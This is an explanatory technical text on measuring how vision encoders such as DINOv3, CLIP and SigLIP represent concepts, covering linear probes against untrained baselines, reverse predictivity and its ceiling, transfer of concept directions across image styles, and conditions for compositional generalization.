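Suppose a single number z between −1 and 1 describes each image, and a layer computes many features of the form max(0, z − t), each with a random threshold t. Each feature is zero up to its threshold and rises in a straight line after it. A weighted sum of these features is a broken line that can bend at every threshold, so with enough thresholds it can approximate any smooth curve. For example, with thresholds 0.1 apart, it can stay within 0.0025 of z², even though nobody chose the thresholds to fit z².

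The same idea works for whole images. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021), a tutorial, describes a recipe by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht: multiply the input by random weights, then apply a fixed nonlinear function such as a cosine. Let ψ(x; ω) be the value of such a feature for image x, where ω stands for its random weights. Many smooth targets z(x) are averages over all possible features, each multiplied by some coefficient β(ω):

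z(x) = average over ω of β(ω)ψ(x; ω).

With d randomly chosen features, the average over that sample approximates the full average, much as a poll approximates public opinion:

ẑ(x) = (1/d)[β(ω₁)ψ(x; ω₁) + … + β(ω_d)ψ(x; ω_d)].

This is a weighted sum of the layer's features, so a linear probe can compute it. Its expected squared error is at most K²B²/d, where d is the number of features, K is the largest absolute value a feature can have, and B² is the average of β(ω)². If K = 1 and B = 3, 900 features are enough to reduce this error to at most 0.01.

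A plane fitted to randomly assigned labels fails on new images, but a readout from random features can be correct on them, so a held-out test doesn't rule out such a readout. Restricting the probe to weighted sums doesn't rule it out either, because the encoder has already applied the nonlinear steps.

The theorem is limited in practice because a target that changes abruptly from one image to the next needs large coefficients, and therefore very many features. Only an experiment can show whether the 768 features of a typical encoder are enough for a given concept.

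### Untrained networks as a baseline

The simplest such experiment is to probe an untrained copy of the encoder. In Alain and Bengio's experiment, random layers cut the digit error from 8% to 2%. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) reports a similar effect in networks that process particle detector data, where untrained versions already did much better than a naive classifier. Training improved a ResNet more than a PointNet, whose random features were especially effective on one of the tasks.

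*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper describes a probe that detects the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a language model, even when all the model's weights are random. It distinguishes errors caused by limited data from a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, which a larger sample would not fix. An example of such a mismatch is taking a probe's success at decoding a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

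*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which studies language models that receive geometric drawings as text, compares its probes with a probe on the drawing's raw numbers, much like the raw-pixel baseline. It also compares them with controls that use shuffled labels and random weights.

If a trained encoder beats these baselines, training or the network's design has made the concept easier to read. The concept may still account for very little of the variation in the feature vectors.

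### Linear world models

To measure how much the concept accounts for, Kutluozen and colleagues use sets of images with known factors, such as the coordinates of every object. Let z̃(x) hold the k factors of image x after whitening, so that each has variance 1 and they are uncorrelated. An encoder f is a linear world model of the factors, with residual level σ², if

f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x),
average of ‖ε(x)‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖².

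The matrix W has one column per factor, and ‖W‖², the sum of its squared entries, is the variance that the factors contribute. The vector μ is the average feature vector, and ε is the remainder, which must be uncorrelated with the factors. If σ² is 0, all the feature vectors lie in an affine subspace of at most k dimensions. If σ² is 4, the variance of the remainder may be up to four times the variance that the factors contribute.

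Any encoder with some linear trace of the factors meets the definition if σ² is large enough, so meeting it is a matter of degree. The term "linear world model" also overstates what the definition requires, since an encoder can meet it for two coordinates without being able to predict anything about the world.

### Reverse predictivity and its ceiling

An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the feature vector. Its R² is the share of the factors' variance that it explains, with 1 for perfect predictions. Reverse predictivity swaps the roles and fits a linear regression that predicts the whole feature vector from the factors:

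R²_rev = 1 − (average of ‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − m‖²) / (average of ‖f(x) − f̄‖²),

where f̄ is the average feature vector, and W_rev and m are the regression's weights and intercept. This is the share of the total variance that the factors explain linearly, much like the measure Lampinen and colleagues used for their easy and hard features. It equals 1/(1 + σ²) for the smallest σ² that satisfies the definition.

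The name comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared image networks with neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The networks' features explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but those responses could not be used to predict many of the networks' units. Predictions between two monkeys were about equally good in both directions, which suggests that the asymmetry is a real difference between networks and brains. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the parts of the networks that matched the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour.

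Suppose an encoder gives 51 numbers per image. Two of them are the object's horizontal and vertical coordinates, each scaled to a variance of 1. The other 49 have a variance of 2 each and are uncorrelated with the coordinates and with one another, though they may still depend on the coordinates nonlinearly, as x² does. A probe that reads the two coordinates makes no errors, so its R² is 1. The reverse R², for predicting all 51 numbers linearly from the coordinates, is only 0.02, because the coordinates account for 2 of the total variance of 2 + 98 = 100.

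*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two scores as 2R²_fwd R²_rev/(R²_fwd + R²_rev), which is low if either score is low. The combined score here is 0.04.

A low reverse R² may be unavoidable if the variance is spread over many directions. Predictions from r independent factors can fill at most r dimensions, and no r-dimensional subspace contains more variance than the first r principal components. The reverse R² therefore cannot exceed

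C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the components in descending order.

In the 51-number example, the two largest variances are both 2, so the ceiling is 0.04, and the coordinates' reverse R² of 0.02 is half of that. If the other 98 units of variance were in just two numbers, 49 in each, the ceiling would be 0.98. The reverse R² would still be 0.02, which is only about 2% of that ceiling.

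### Spectral concentration and transfer

Spectral concentration measures how closely the leading components follow the factors. It is the reverse R² recomputed on the first r components after whitening, which gives each component variance 1. The result is the average share of variance in these components that is linear in the factors.

In the 51-number example, spectral concentration is 0 because the two leading components come from the 49 other numbers. Raising the variance of each coordinate from 1 to 3 would make the coordinates the leading components and raise spectral concentration to 1, but the reverse R² would rise only to 6/104, or about 0.06. A factor can therefore lie on an encoder's leading axes even when most of the representation's variance comes from other things.

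The last measurement is transfer, in which researchers fit a probe on images in one visual style and test it, without refitting, on images in another. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses "strong decodability" for a probe that still works after a deliberate change to the input, and "weak decodability" for success on images like those used to fit the probe.

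### A simulation with known answers

Kutluozen and colleagues tried the measurements on small networks whose factors were the two coordinates of a point in a square. The networks received 256 random cosines of the coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. The researchers left some networks untrained and trained others to output the coordinates through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks a network's weights. These are the results for networks with 1,024 features.

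| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Probe R² outside the fitted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.89 |

A probe scored nearly perfectly even on untrained networks with only about 100 features. But the points formed a saddle when the two coordinates decoded from an untrained network were plotted against the highest-variance direction that the probe does not use. After training with weight decay, they formed a flat plane, and the first two principal components explained 99.6% of the variance, compared with 25% in the untrained network.

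The researchers attribute the effect of weight decay to the large weights a readout needs to recover a factor from a direction with little variance. Penalising those weights therefore favours networks in which the factors account for more variance. But the penalty applied to every weight in the network, so it may also have removed unused variation directly.

The theory predicts that the reverse R² of random features approaches zero as the unrelated variation grows, but it levelled off near 0.2, probably in part because the coordinates already explained 25% of the variance of the cosines. Spectral concentration was also a weaker test than expected, because it was 0.71 for untrained networks with 1,024 features, although much lower for narrower ones.

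### DINOv3 on SVG-World

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of 20,000 computer-drawn scenes, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the factors of interest are each figure's two position coordinates, twelve in all. Both styles use the same layout, so a probe fitted in one style has an exact counterpart in the other.

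The main tests used the 768-dimensional class token of a DINOv3 model. A linear probe recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88 on held-out images, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. This comparison was unfair to the untrained network because a fixed penalty on large weights constrained the probe more on the random features, whose variance was 14 to 29 times smaller. Tuning the penalty for each encoder raised the untrained score to 0.66 and the trained score to 0.91. The remaining gap was largest for the animals, which are small in the picture.

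The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained encoder and 0.02 for the untrained one. In the trained encoder, the positions left about 4.6 times as much variance unexplained as they explained. In the underwater style, the reverse R² was 0.21 and the ceiling was 0.61, so it reached 35% of the ceiling, compared with 5% for the untrained encoder.

Most of the variance that the positions did explain lay in the leading components. The first 17 components held 90% of it in the trained encoder, compared with the first 55 to 59 in the untrained encoders. After whitening, the reverse R² was 0.17 for the first 32 components, 0.11 for the first 64 and 0.01 for all 768. Kutluozen and colleagues describe this as concentration in the top 32 to 64 components. They also note that the score must fall as components are added, even in a perfect linear world model, because whitening magnifies the minor directions.

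The whitened scores are easier to interpret when converted to probe scores. Because the twelve positions vary independently, multiplying the score for m components by m/12 gives the average R² of a probe limited to those components. This average is roughly 0.26 for 12 components, 0.46 for 32 and 0.61 for 64, so keeping only 64 components before fitting a probe would lose about a third of what a probe can recover from the full vector.

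Positions are easier to decode in SVG-World than they would be in ordinary pictures. Each person and animal moves in its own fixed lane, so a probe doesn't have to identify which object is which. In an earlier benchmark with two faces that could appear anywhere, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every factor, even with the trained encoder.

### Changing the style and the encoder

For the transfer test, the researchers averaged DINOv3's patch vectors and centred the features separately in each style. The correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. With random weights, it averaged 0.51 within a style and 0.23 across styles. The trained encoder's advantage was therefore almost the same within a style (0.41) as across styles (0.42), and Kutluozen and colleagues regard this as the strongest sign that DINOv3 represents position in a way that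 doesn't depend on style.

The probe transferred only partly, even though the gap did not change. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83% of the variance, and one of 0.65 to about 42%. Even the lower figure assumes that someone corrects the scale of the predictions in the new style. Without this correction, the class-token probe had an R² of −58.8, far worse than always guessing the average position. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new images, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

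The next table compares encoders on the same scenes, with scores averaged over the two styles and a tuned penalty. Each cell gives the trained encoder's score, then the untrained encoder's. DeiT is a vision transformer trained on category labels. The last row uses the images themselves, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

| Features | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
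|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
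| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | not reported | not reported |

All six transformers had a much higher reverse R² than their untrained versions. Position was slightly easier to decode from larger DINOv3 models but accounted for less of their variance. Decoding from the untrained DINOv3 models also improved with size, from 0.45 with 384 numbers per vector to 0.74 with 1,024, as the random-features argument would suggest. Architecture also matters, since untrained CLIP scored only 0.45 with 768 numbers.

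Decoding was slightly better from an untrained ResNet-50, whose representation has 2,048 numbers, than from the trained one, and it transferred better across styles. Kutluozen and colleagues leave this network out of their overall counts because its untrained version also has uncalibrated normalisation layers.

A linear probe on the pixels was nearly perfect, and the positions took up a larger share of the ceiling in the pixels than in the class token of any of the six transformers. The large gap between trained and untrained transformers may therefore partly reflect how thoroughly random attention layers scramble the image. It does not show that training made position more prominent than it already was in the image. A transfer test on pixels would help show what the trained encoders add.

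### Photographs and simpler benchmarks

Kutluozen and colleagues repeated the analysis on CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and on three benchmarks with known factors. dSprites contains plain white shapes, 3D Shapes contains coloured objects in a room, and MPI3D contains realistic renderings of an object on a robot arm. These are the results for the class token of the base DINOv3 model, again with the trained score first.

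| Images | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

The results on CelebA match those on SVG-World. Across DINOv3 and CLIP, the CelebA attributes reached 28–36% of the ceiling with trained weights and 7–11% with random ones. The results on dSprites and 3D Shapes do not fit this pattern. On dSprites, training made the factors easier to decode but greatly reduced their share of the variance. On 3D Shapes, the factors could be decoded equally well from the trained and the untrained encoder, but the untrained one came much closer to a linear world model.

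This seems to happen because the pictures are simple. Each shows one object against a plain background, so position, size and colour account for much of the variation between pixels. On 3D Shapes, the pixels alone have a reverse R² of 0.84. A random encoder that stays close to its input keeps this structure.

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that high scores are necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model. But by their definition, a reverse R² near 1 is sufficient, because it means σ² is near 0. The untrained encoders show instead that an encoder can largely meet the definition without having learned anything.

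The results also depend on how researchers encode the factors. The 3D Shapes scores in the table use a sine and a cosine for each cyclic factor. With one number per factor instead, the difference in reverse R² between trained and untrained DINOv3 changed from −0.56 to +0.08. This difference changed sign with the encoding in two of the six pairings of DINOv3 or CLIP with a benchmark.

Ordinary probes can be just as sensitive to the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% in a middle layer.

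### How much a low score counts against an encoder

There is no reason to expect most of a general-purpose encoder's variance to come from twelve coordinates or 40 facial attributes. Photographs differ in many other ways, and the training objectives of DINOv3 and CLIP do not include those coordinates or attributes. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should expect a pretrained encoder to be a strict linear world model. Dividing by the ceiling only partly corrects for the other variation, because the ceiling depends on how the variance is spread across directions, not on how much else there is to represent.

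This defence is weaker on SVG-World. Twenty numbers completely determine each scene: the twelve positions, four facing directions and four skin hues. The variance that the positions do not explain must come from the facing directions, the hues and the features' nonlinear dependence on position. The published figures do not show how much comes from each.

Curvature is not necessarily a fault either. Suppose an encoder represents an angle θ, spread evenly from −π to π, by the two numbers cos θ and sin θ. Nothing else affects the vectors, and they identify every angle. The reverse R² is 3/π², or about 0.30, if a researcher enters θ as a single number, but it is 1 if the researcher enters the sine and cosine as two factors. So a low score may mean only that the factor has the wrong form for a linear regression.

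Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration also undervalue concepts in superposition or on low-variance directions, such as Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest transfer tests and sparse autoencoders for these concepts, and methods such as kernel PCA for concepts with curved representations.

An R² of 0.88 justifies the claim that positions are linearly decodable from DINOv3 on scenes like these, but not the stronger claim that position is one of the main axes along which DINOv3 arranges images. The reverse R² of 0.18 is evidence against that stronger claim. For claims about how a representation is organised, Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting the reverse R² with its ceiling, the components that contain the explained variance, and the probe's performance under changed conditions. The pixel results are a reason to report the same measurements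 for the input as well.

Kutluozen and colleagues also expect that concept directions from encoders with low scores will work for steering on familiar images but fail more often on new combinations and styles. They have not tested this, and their table gives it little support. Among the six transformers' class tokens, the large DINOv3 model's had the lowest reverse R² and the highest correlation across styles.

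## Whether a concept direction holds for other kinds of image

When Kutluozen and colleagues moved a probe from underwater scenes to Western ones, only the drawing style changed. Pictures of a concept such as "three" can have much less in common, such as a handwritten digit, a hand with three raised fingers and three balls on a table. An encoder may separate twos from threes within each kind of picture but use a different direction for each kind.

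### Three meanings of "linear"

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) distinguish three claims that researchers call linear. Two images that differ in only one concept, such as a red circle and a red triangle, have feature vectors x and x′. The difference x′ − x is the shift that the change of shape produces.

- Linear separability: a plane divides the circles from the triangles.
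- Directional linearity: every shift from circle to triangle is a multiple of one vector v, so x′ − x = αv, where α can vary from pair to pair. The linear representation hypothesis makes this claim about concepts in general.
- Additive linearity: every shift from circle to triangle is the same vector, so x′ − x = v.

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) define the additive version so that the vector for a red triangle is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "triangle". They prove this is equivalent to saying that the shift between two images that differ in one concept does not depend on what the images share. Ten colours and ten shapes would then give 100 vectors that span at most 19 dimensions, whereas 100 vectors in arbitrary positions would span more. Their tests used CLIP's vectors for phrases. The phrase "green house" is a likely exception to the additive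 rule because it has a meaning of its own.

In the following example, the first claim holds and the other two fail.

| | Circle | Triangle | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Blue | (3, −3) | (3, −1) | (0, 2) |

The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates the circles from the triangles, but the two shifts are at right angles. A separating plane guarantees only that every shift crosses it from the same side, meaning w·(x′ − x) > 0, and two shifts can meet this condition while pointing in almost opposite directions. An SVM fitted to the red images alone would have the boundary x₁ = 1 and classify both blue images as triangles.

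A concept can also be additive without being linearly separable. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, which is 0 for a red circle, 2 for a red triangle, 3 for a blue circle and 5 for a blue triangle. Changing a circle to a triangle always adds 2, so shape is additive, but no threshold separates the shapes because the blue circle lies between the two triangles. With these two concepts, this happens only if colour and shape move the vector along the same line.

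Neuroscientists also use transfer tests to look for a shared direction. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in two monkeys that had to repeat or change their previous choice, depending on a visual cue. While the cue was visible, a linear classifier could decode which rule applied from the first monkey's neurons, but a classifier fitted under some conditions was at chance under others. In the second monkey, a classifier fitted under some conditions also worked under others. The two monkeys were equally accurate at the task.

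### Pairing images and scoring the direction

Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 encoders, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP, DINO and masked autoencoders as well as networks trained on labels. They chose ten concept changes and collected several visually different groups of images for each. For "two to three", the groups were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and drawn dots, with 100 images per number in each group. For "young to old", the groups were faces and hands. Seven of the changes, such as "clean to dirty", came from MIT-States, a collection of labelled photographs, with 30 images per state in each group.

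A photograph of a dirty kitchen rarely has a partner that shows the same kitchen clean, so the researchers built approximate pairs. Within each group, they matched every image of the first kind with one of the second to minimize the total distance between paired feature vectors. This assumes that images with nearby vectors are alike in other respects. The distances also come from the encoder being tested, so different encoders may pair the images differently.

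Each pair gives a shift Δ. Direction consistency within a group is the average cosine between each shift and the mean of the others:

within-group score = average over k of cos(Δₖ, mean of the other shifts).

Leaving out the pair under test prevents it from matching a direction it helped to set. For the score across groups, the direction comes from one group, S, and the shifts from another, S′:

across-group score = average over t of cos(Δ′ₜ, v_S).

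The pairing does not affect v_S, because the mean of the shifts is always the average vector of the second kind of image minus the average vector of the first. Better pairs only reduce the scatter of the individual shifts around that mean.

As a baseline, the researchers replaced the matched pairs with random pairs drawn from all the images for that concept. A score counted only if it was significantly above this baseline. With m groups there are m² tests, so they required p < 0.05/m². They call it "fragmented linearity" when a concept has a consistent direction within groups but not across them. The fragmentation score is the share of across-group tests that fail.

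### One concept, several directions

Sonthalia and colleagues found a consistent direction in 99.1% of 2,530 within-group tests, but in only 52.2% of 13,984 across-group tests. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the 46 encoders' average consistency within groups and their average consistency across groups.

| Change | Within-group tests passed (%) | Across-group tests passed (%) | Rank correlation |
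|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.89 |
| Young to old | 100.0 | 94.6 | 0.53 |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 | 0.77 |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0 | 81.7 | 0.57 |
| Bright to dark | 99.5 | 77.2 | 0.79 |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0 | 68.5 | 0.38 |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 | 0.59 |
| Two to three | 100.0 | 46.9 | 0.68 |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8 | 44.7 | 0.51 |
| Dry to wet | 97.8 | 18.3 | 0.52 |

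The directions for object identity and age carried over between almost all groups of images. The researchers suggest this is because the visual cue stays the same. For example, a horse has the same outline in a photograph and a sketch, and both faces and hands wrinkle with age, whereas three fingers and a handwritten 3 have no visual cue in common.

The overall figure of 52.2% gives more weight to concepts with more groups, which supply more pairs. If each concept counted equally, the average would be 67%. The tests were also stricter for some concepts than others. Age, with two groups, needed a p-value below 0.0125, while an attribute with ten groups needed one below 0.0005 and had only 30 images per state. The test may therefore have missed weak shared directions in some of the failed cases.

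The next table compares five of the encoders. It includes only the across-group cosines that passed the test, out of 12 tested for each concept.

| Encoder | Counting: cosine within | Counting: cosine across | Counting: tests failed | Cleanliness: cosine across | Cleanliness: tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on labels | 0.45–0.59 | 0.03–0.05 | 8 | 0.05 | 11 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47–0.61 | 0.08–0.12 | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 7 |
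| Masked autoencoder | 0.52–0.67 | 0.30–0.34 | 10 | 0.16–0.61 | 5 |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 | 0 | 0.09–0.25 | 1 |
| SigLIP | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 | 0 | 0.13–0.28 | 1 |

The label-trained transformer had a clear direction for "two to three" in every group, but the directions had almost nothing in common across groups. Even in the four tests it passed, the cosines were 0.05 or less. In DINOv3, dots, fingers and spheres shared a weak direction, but handwritten digits shared no direction with any of them. CLIP and SigLIP passed every counting test, possibly because they were trained on captions, which can use the word "three" for a digit, a hand or a set of balls. The study cannot confirm this because the existing models it compared also differ in their training images.

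The masked autoencoder, which was trained without captions, had the closest match of all on cleanliness. Its directions for kitchens and rooms had across-group scores of 0.57 and 0.61, compared with 0.25 and 0.19 for CLIP. Such a direction may reflect something simpler than cleanliness, such as clutter or lighting, which may also differ between the clean and dirty photographs.

### How far apart the directions are

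Across-group cosines are low partly because the pairs are imperfect. Suppose all the shifts in group S′ have the same length L, and their mean, v_S′, has length D. Apart from the small effect of leaving one pair out,

within-group score = D/L
across-group score = (D/L) × cos(v_S, v_S′).

Dividing the cross-group score by the within-group score gives the cosine between the two groups' mean directions. In CLIP, the direction from digits scored 0.26 on fingers, where the within-group score was 0.74, so the cosine is about 0.35. The direction from fingers scored 0.23 on digits, where the within-group score was 0.66, which also gives about 0.35. The two directions are therefore roughly 70° apart. The angle is about 86° for dots and fingers in the label-trained transformer, and about 45° for dots and spheres in SigLIP. All three pairs passed the significance test, although the first two are far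 from sharing a single direction.

The rank correlation of 0.68 for counting means that, of two encoders, the one that scores higher within groups also scores higher across groups about 84% of the time. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that as the structure within groups gets stronger, the separate directions converge towards an abstract one, though they do not claim that one causes the other. But D/L appears in the formula for both scores, so an encoder whose shifts scatter less will score higher on both, even if the angles between its directions are no smaller. Many of the 46 encoders are also closely related, so they are not independent evidence.

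### Using a direction on a new group

The researchers also used each direction as a probe on groups that had played no part in finding it. For a direction v_S from one group, they classified an image x from another group as a "three" if

(x − μ)·v_S > 0,

where μ is the average vector of ten images from the new group, five of each kind. Probes were more accurate in encoders with higher across-group consistency. The rank correlation was 0.77 for counting, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for foggy and sunny scenes.

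This rule uses the direction from the old group but sets the threshold using labelled images from the new one. It would work on the one-number encoder with values 0, 2, 3 and 5, where no single threshold separates the shapes. If the rule works, the two groups share a useful direction, but one fixed plane may not work for both.

Two directions with a small cosine between them may still affect a model's output in similar ways. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed directions for six emotions separately from written stories and from pictures. For the same emotion in the same model, the text and image directions had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31. They then added each direction to the image features while the model processed photographs of faces.

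In Qwen3-VL, the image-derived directions raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 4.96 on average, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 140. They lowered the log-probability of the other emotions by 1.43. Text-derived directions had similar effects in all three models tested, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

Changing the collection of face pictures altered the relationships among the six emotions more than changing the model did. The direction for fear was closest to anger with one collection and closer to surprise with another.

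### What new combinations require

The groups in the counting study can be treated as values of a second concept, "kind of image". A handwritten 3 is then an unfamiliar combination for a classifier trained on twos and threes shown only as fingers. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove conditions that feature vectors must meet for classifiers to handle all such combinations.

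The theorem covers k yes-or-no concepts, with one vector for each of the 2ᵏ combinations. The encoder is frozen, and gradient descent fits a linear classifier for each concept by logistic regression without a regularization penalty. On separable data, the direction of the classifier's weights approaches that of the widest-margin classifier. The training set may be any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half, or any one combination plus the k others that each differ from it in one concept.

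The theorem assumes three conditions:

- Divisibility: for every combination of answers, some point in the feature space receives those answers.
- Transferability: whichever permitted training set researchers use, the classifiers are correct on all 2ᵏ combinations.
- Stability: the classifiers give every image the same probabilities, whichever permitted training set they come from.

Under these conditions, the vectors must be additive, and the shifts for different concepts must be perpendicular. With two concepts, the four vectors must form a rectangle.

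The red and blue shapes in the first example do not form a rectangle. Training on every image except the blue triangle gives the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which classifies the blue triangle correctly. Training on every image except the blue circle gives the line x₁ = 1, which misclassifies the blue circle as a triangle. Transferability and stability fail, although a line separates the circles from the triangles perfectly.

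A training set built around a red circle shows why the conditions force a rectangle. It contains the red circle and one other image for each way of changing a single property, so only one image is a triangle. That triangle must lie on the edge of the margin, with a score of exactly +1. Every combination of properties is the only triangle or the only circle in some permitted training set, and stability keeps the plane the same across all of these sets. So every triangle scores +1 and every circle scores −1, whatever their other properties.

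The weight vector w for shape is parallel to the shortest segment between the lone triangle and the convex hull of the circles. Uselis and colleagues compare this training set with the one built around the red triangle and show that the segment must end at the red circle, which differs from the red triangle only in shape. The shift from circle to triangle is therefore 2w/‖w‖². This shift is the same for every colour, so the vectors are additive. Changing the shape doesn't change the colour score, so the shape shift must also be perpendicular to the weight vector for colour, and therefore to the colour shift.

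In this setting, additive vectors with perpendicular shifts are also sufficient for the classifiers to handle every combination. The proof depends on stability. Without it, each vector can be anywhere in the region where the classifiers give the right answers. The researchers give examples with perfect classification in which an additive model explains as little as 32% of the variance.

They also prove that linear classifiers can identify every combination of k concepts only if the vectors have at least k dimensions. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations. If every combination can occur, linear probes must therefore fail on some of them under superposition, where there are more concepts than dimensions.

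The assumptions are much stricter than anything found in practice. Real images of the same combination have different vectors, and nobody needs identical probabilities from every possible training set. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that approximate stability would be more realistic. They also note that researchers normally train an encoder once on one dataset, instead of keeping it fixed while the training combinations change.

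### How close trained encoders come

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models meet these requirements on three datasets with known factors, such as shape, size and position. They averaged the vectors of all images that shared a value of a factor, then predicted each image's vector as the sum of the averages for its values. Before scoring the predictions, they whitened the vectors and kept only the directions that linear probes for these factors used. Their score is therefore not low simply because the vectors also contain other information, whereas the reverse R² of Kutluozen and colleagues can be.

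The additive model explained about 40–60% of the variance in trained encoders, compared with 12–42% for the random baseline. Shifts for different concepts had an average absolute cosine of 0.09–0.12, where 0 is perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder and about 0.03 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions. The trained encoders therefore come much closer to meeting the perpendicular requirement than the additive one.

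The researchers then trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher additive score were more accurate on the unseen combinations, and the untrained encoder scored lowest on both measures. This is consistent with the theorem but does not confirm it, because a better encoder could score higher on both for other reasons.

The variety of the training images seems to affect whether additive structure develops. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports experiments on networks trained from scratch on controlled sets of images. More images of the same combinations did not help the networks with new combinations, but more concept values and more combinations did. At moderate variety, the features distinguished the concepts but were not additive. They became additive only at high variety. The paper also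 proves that once features are additive, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.
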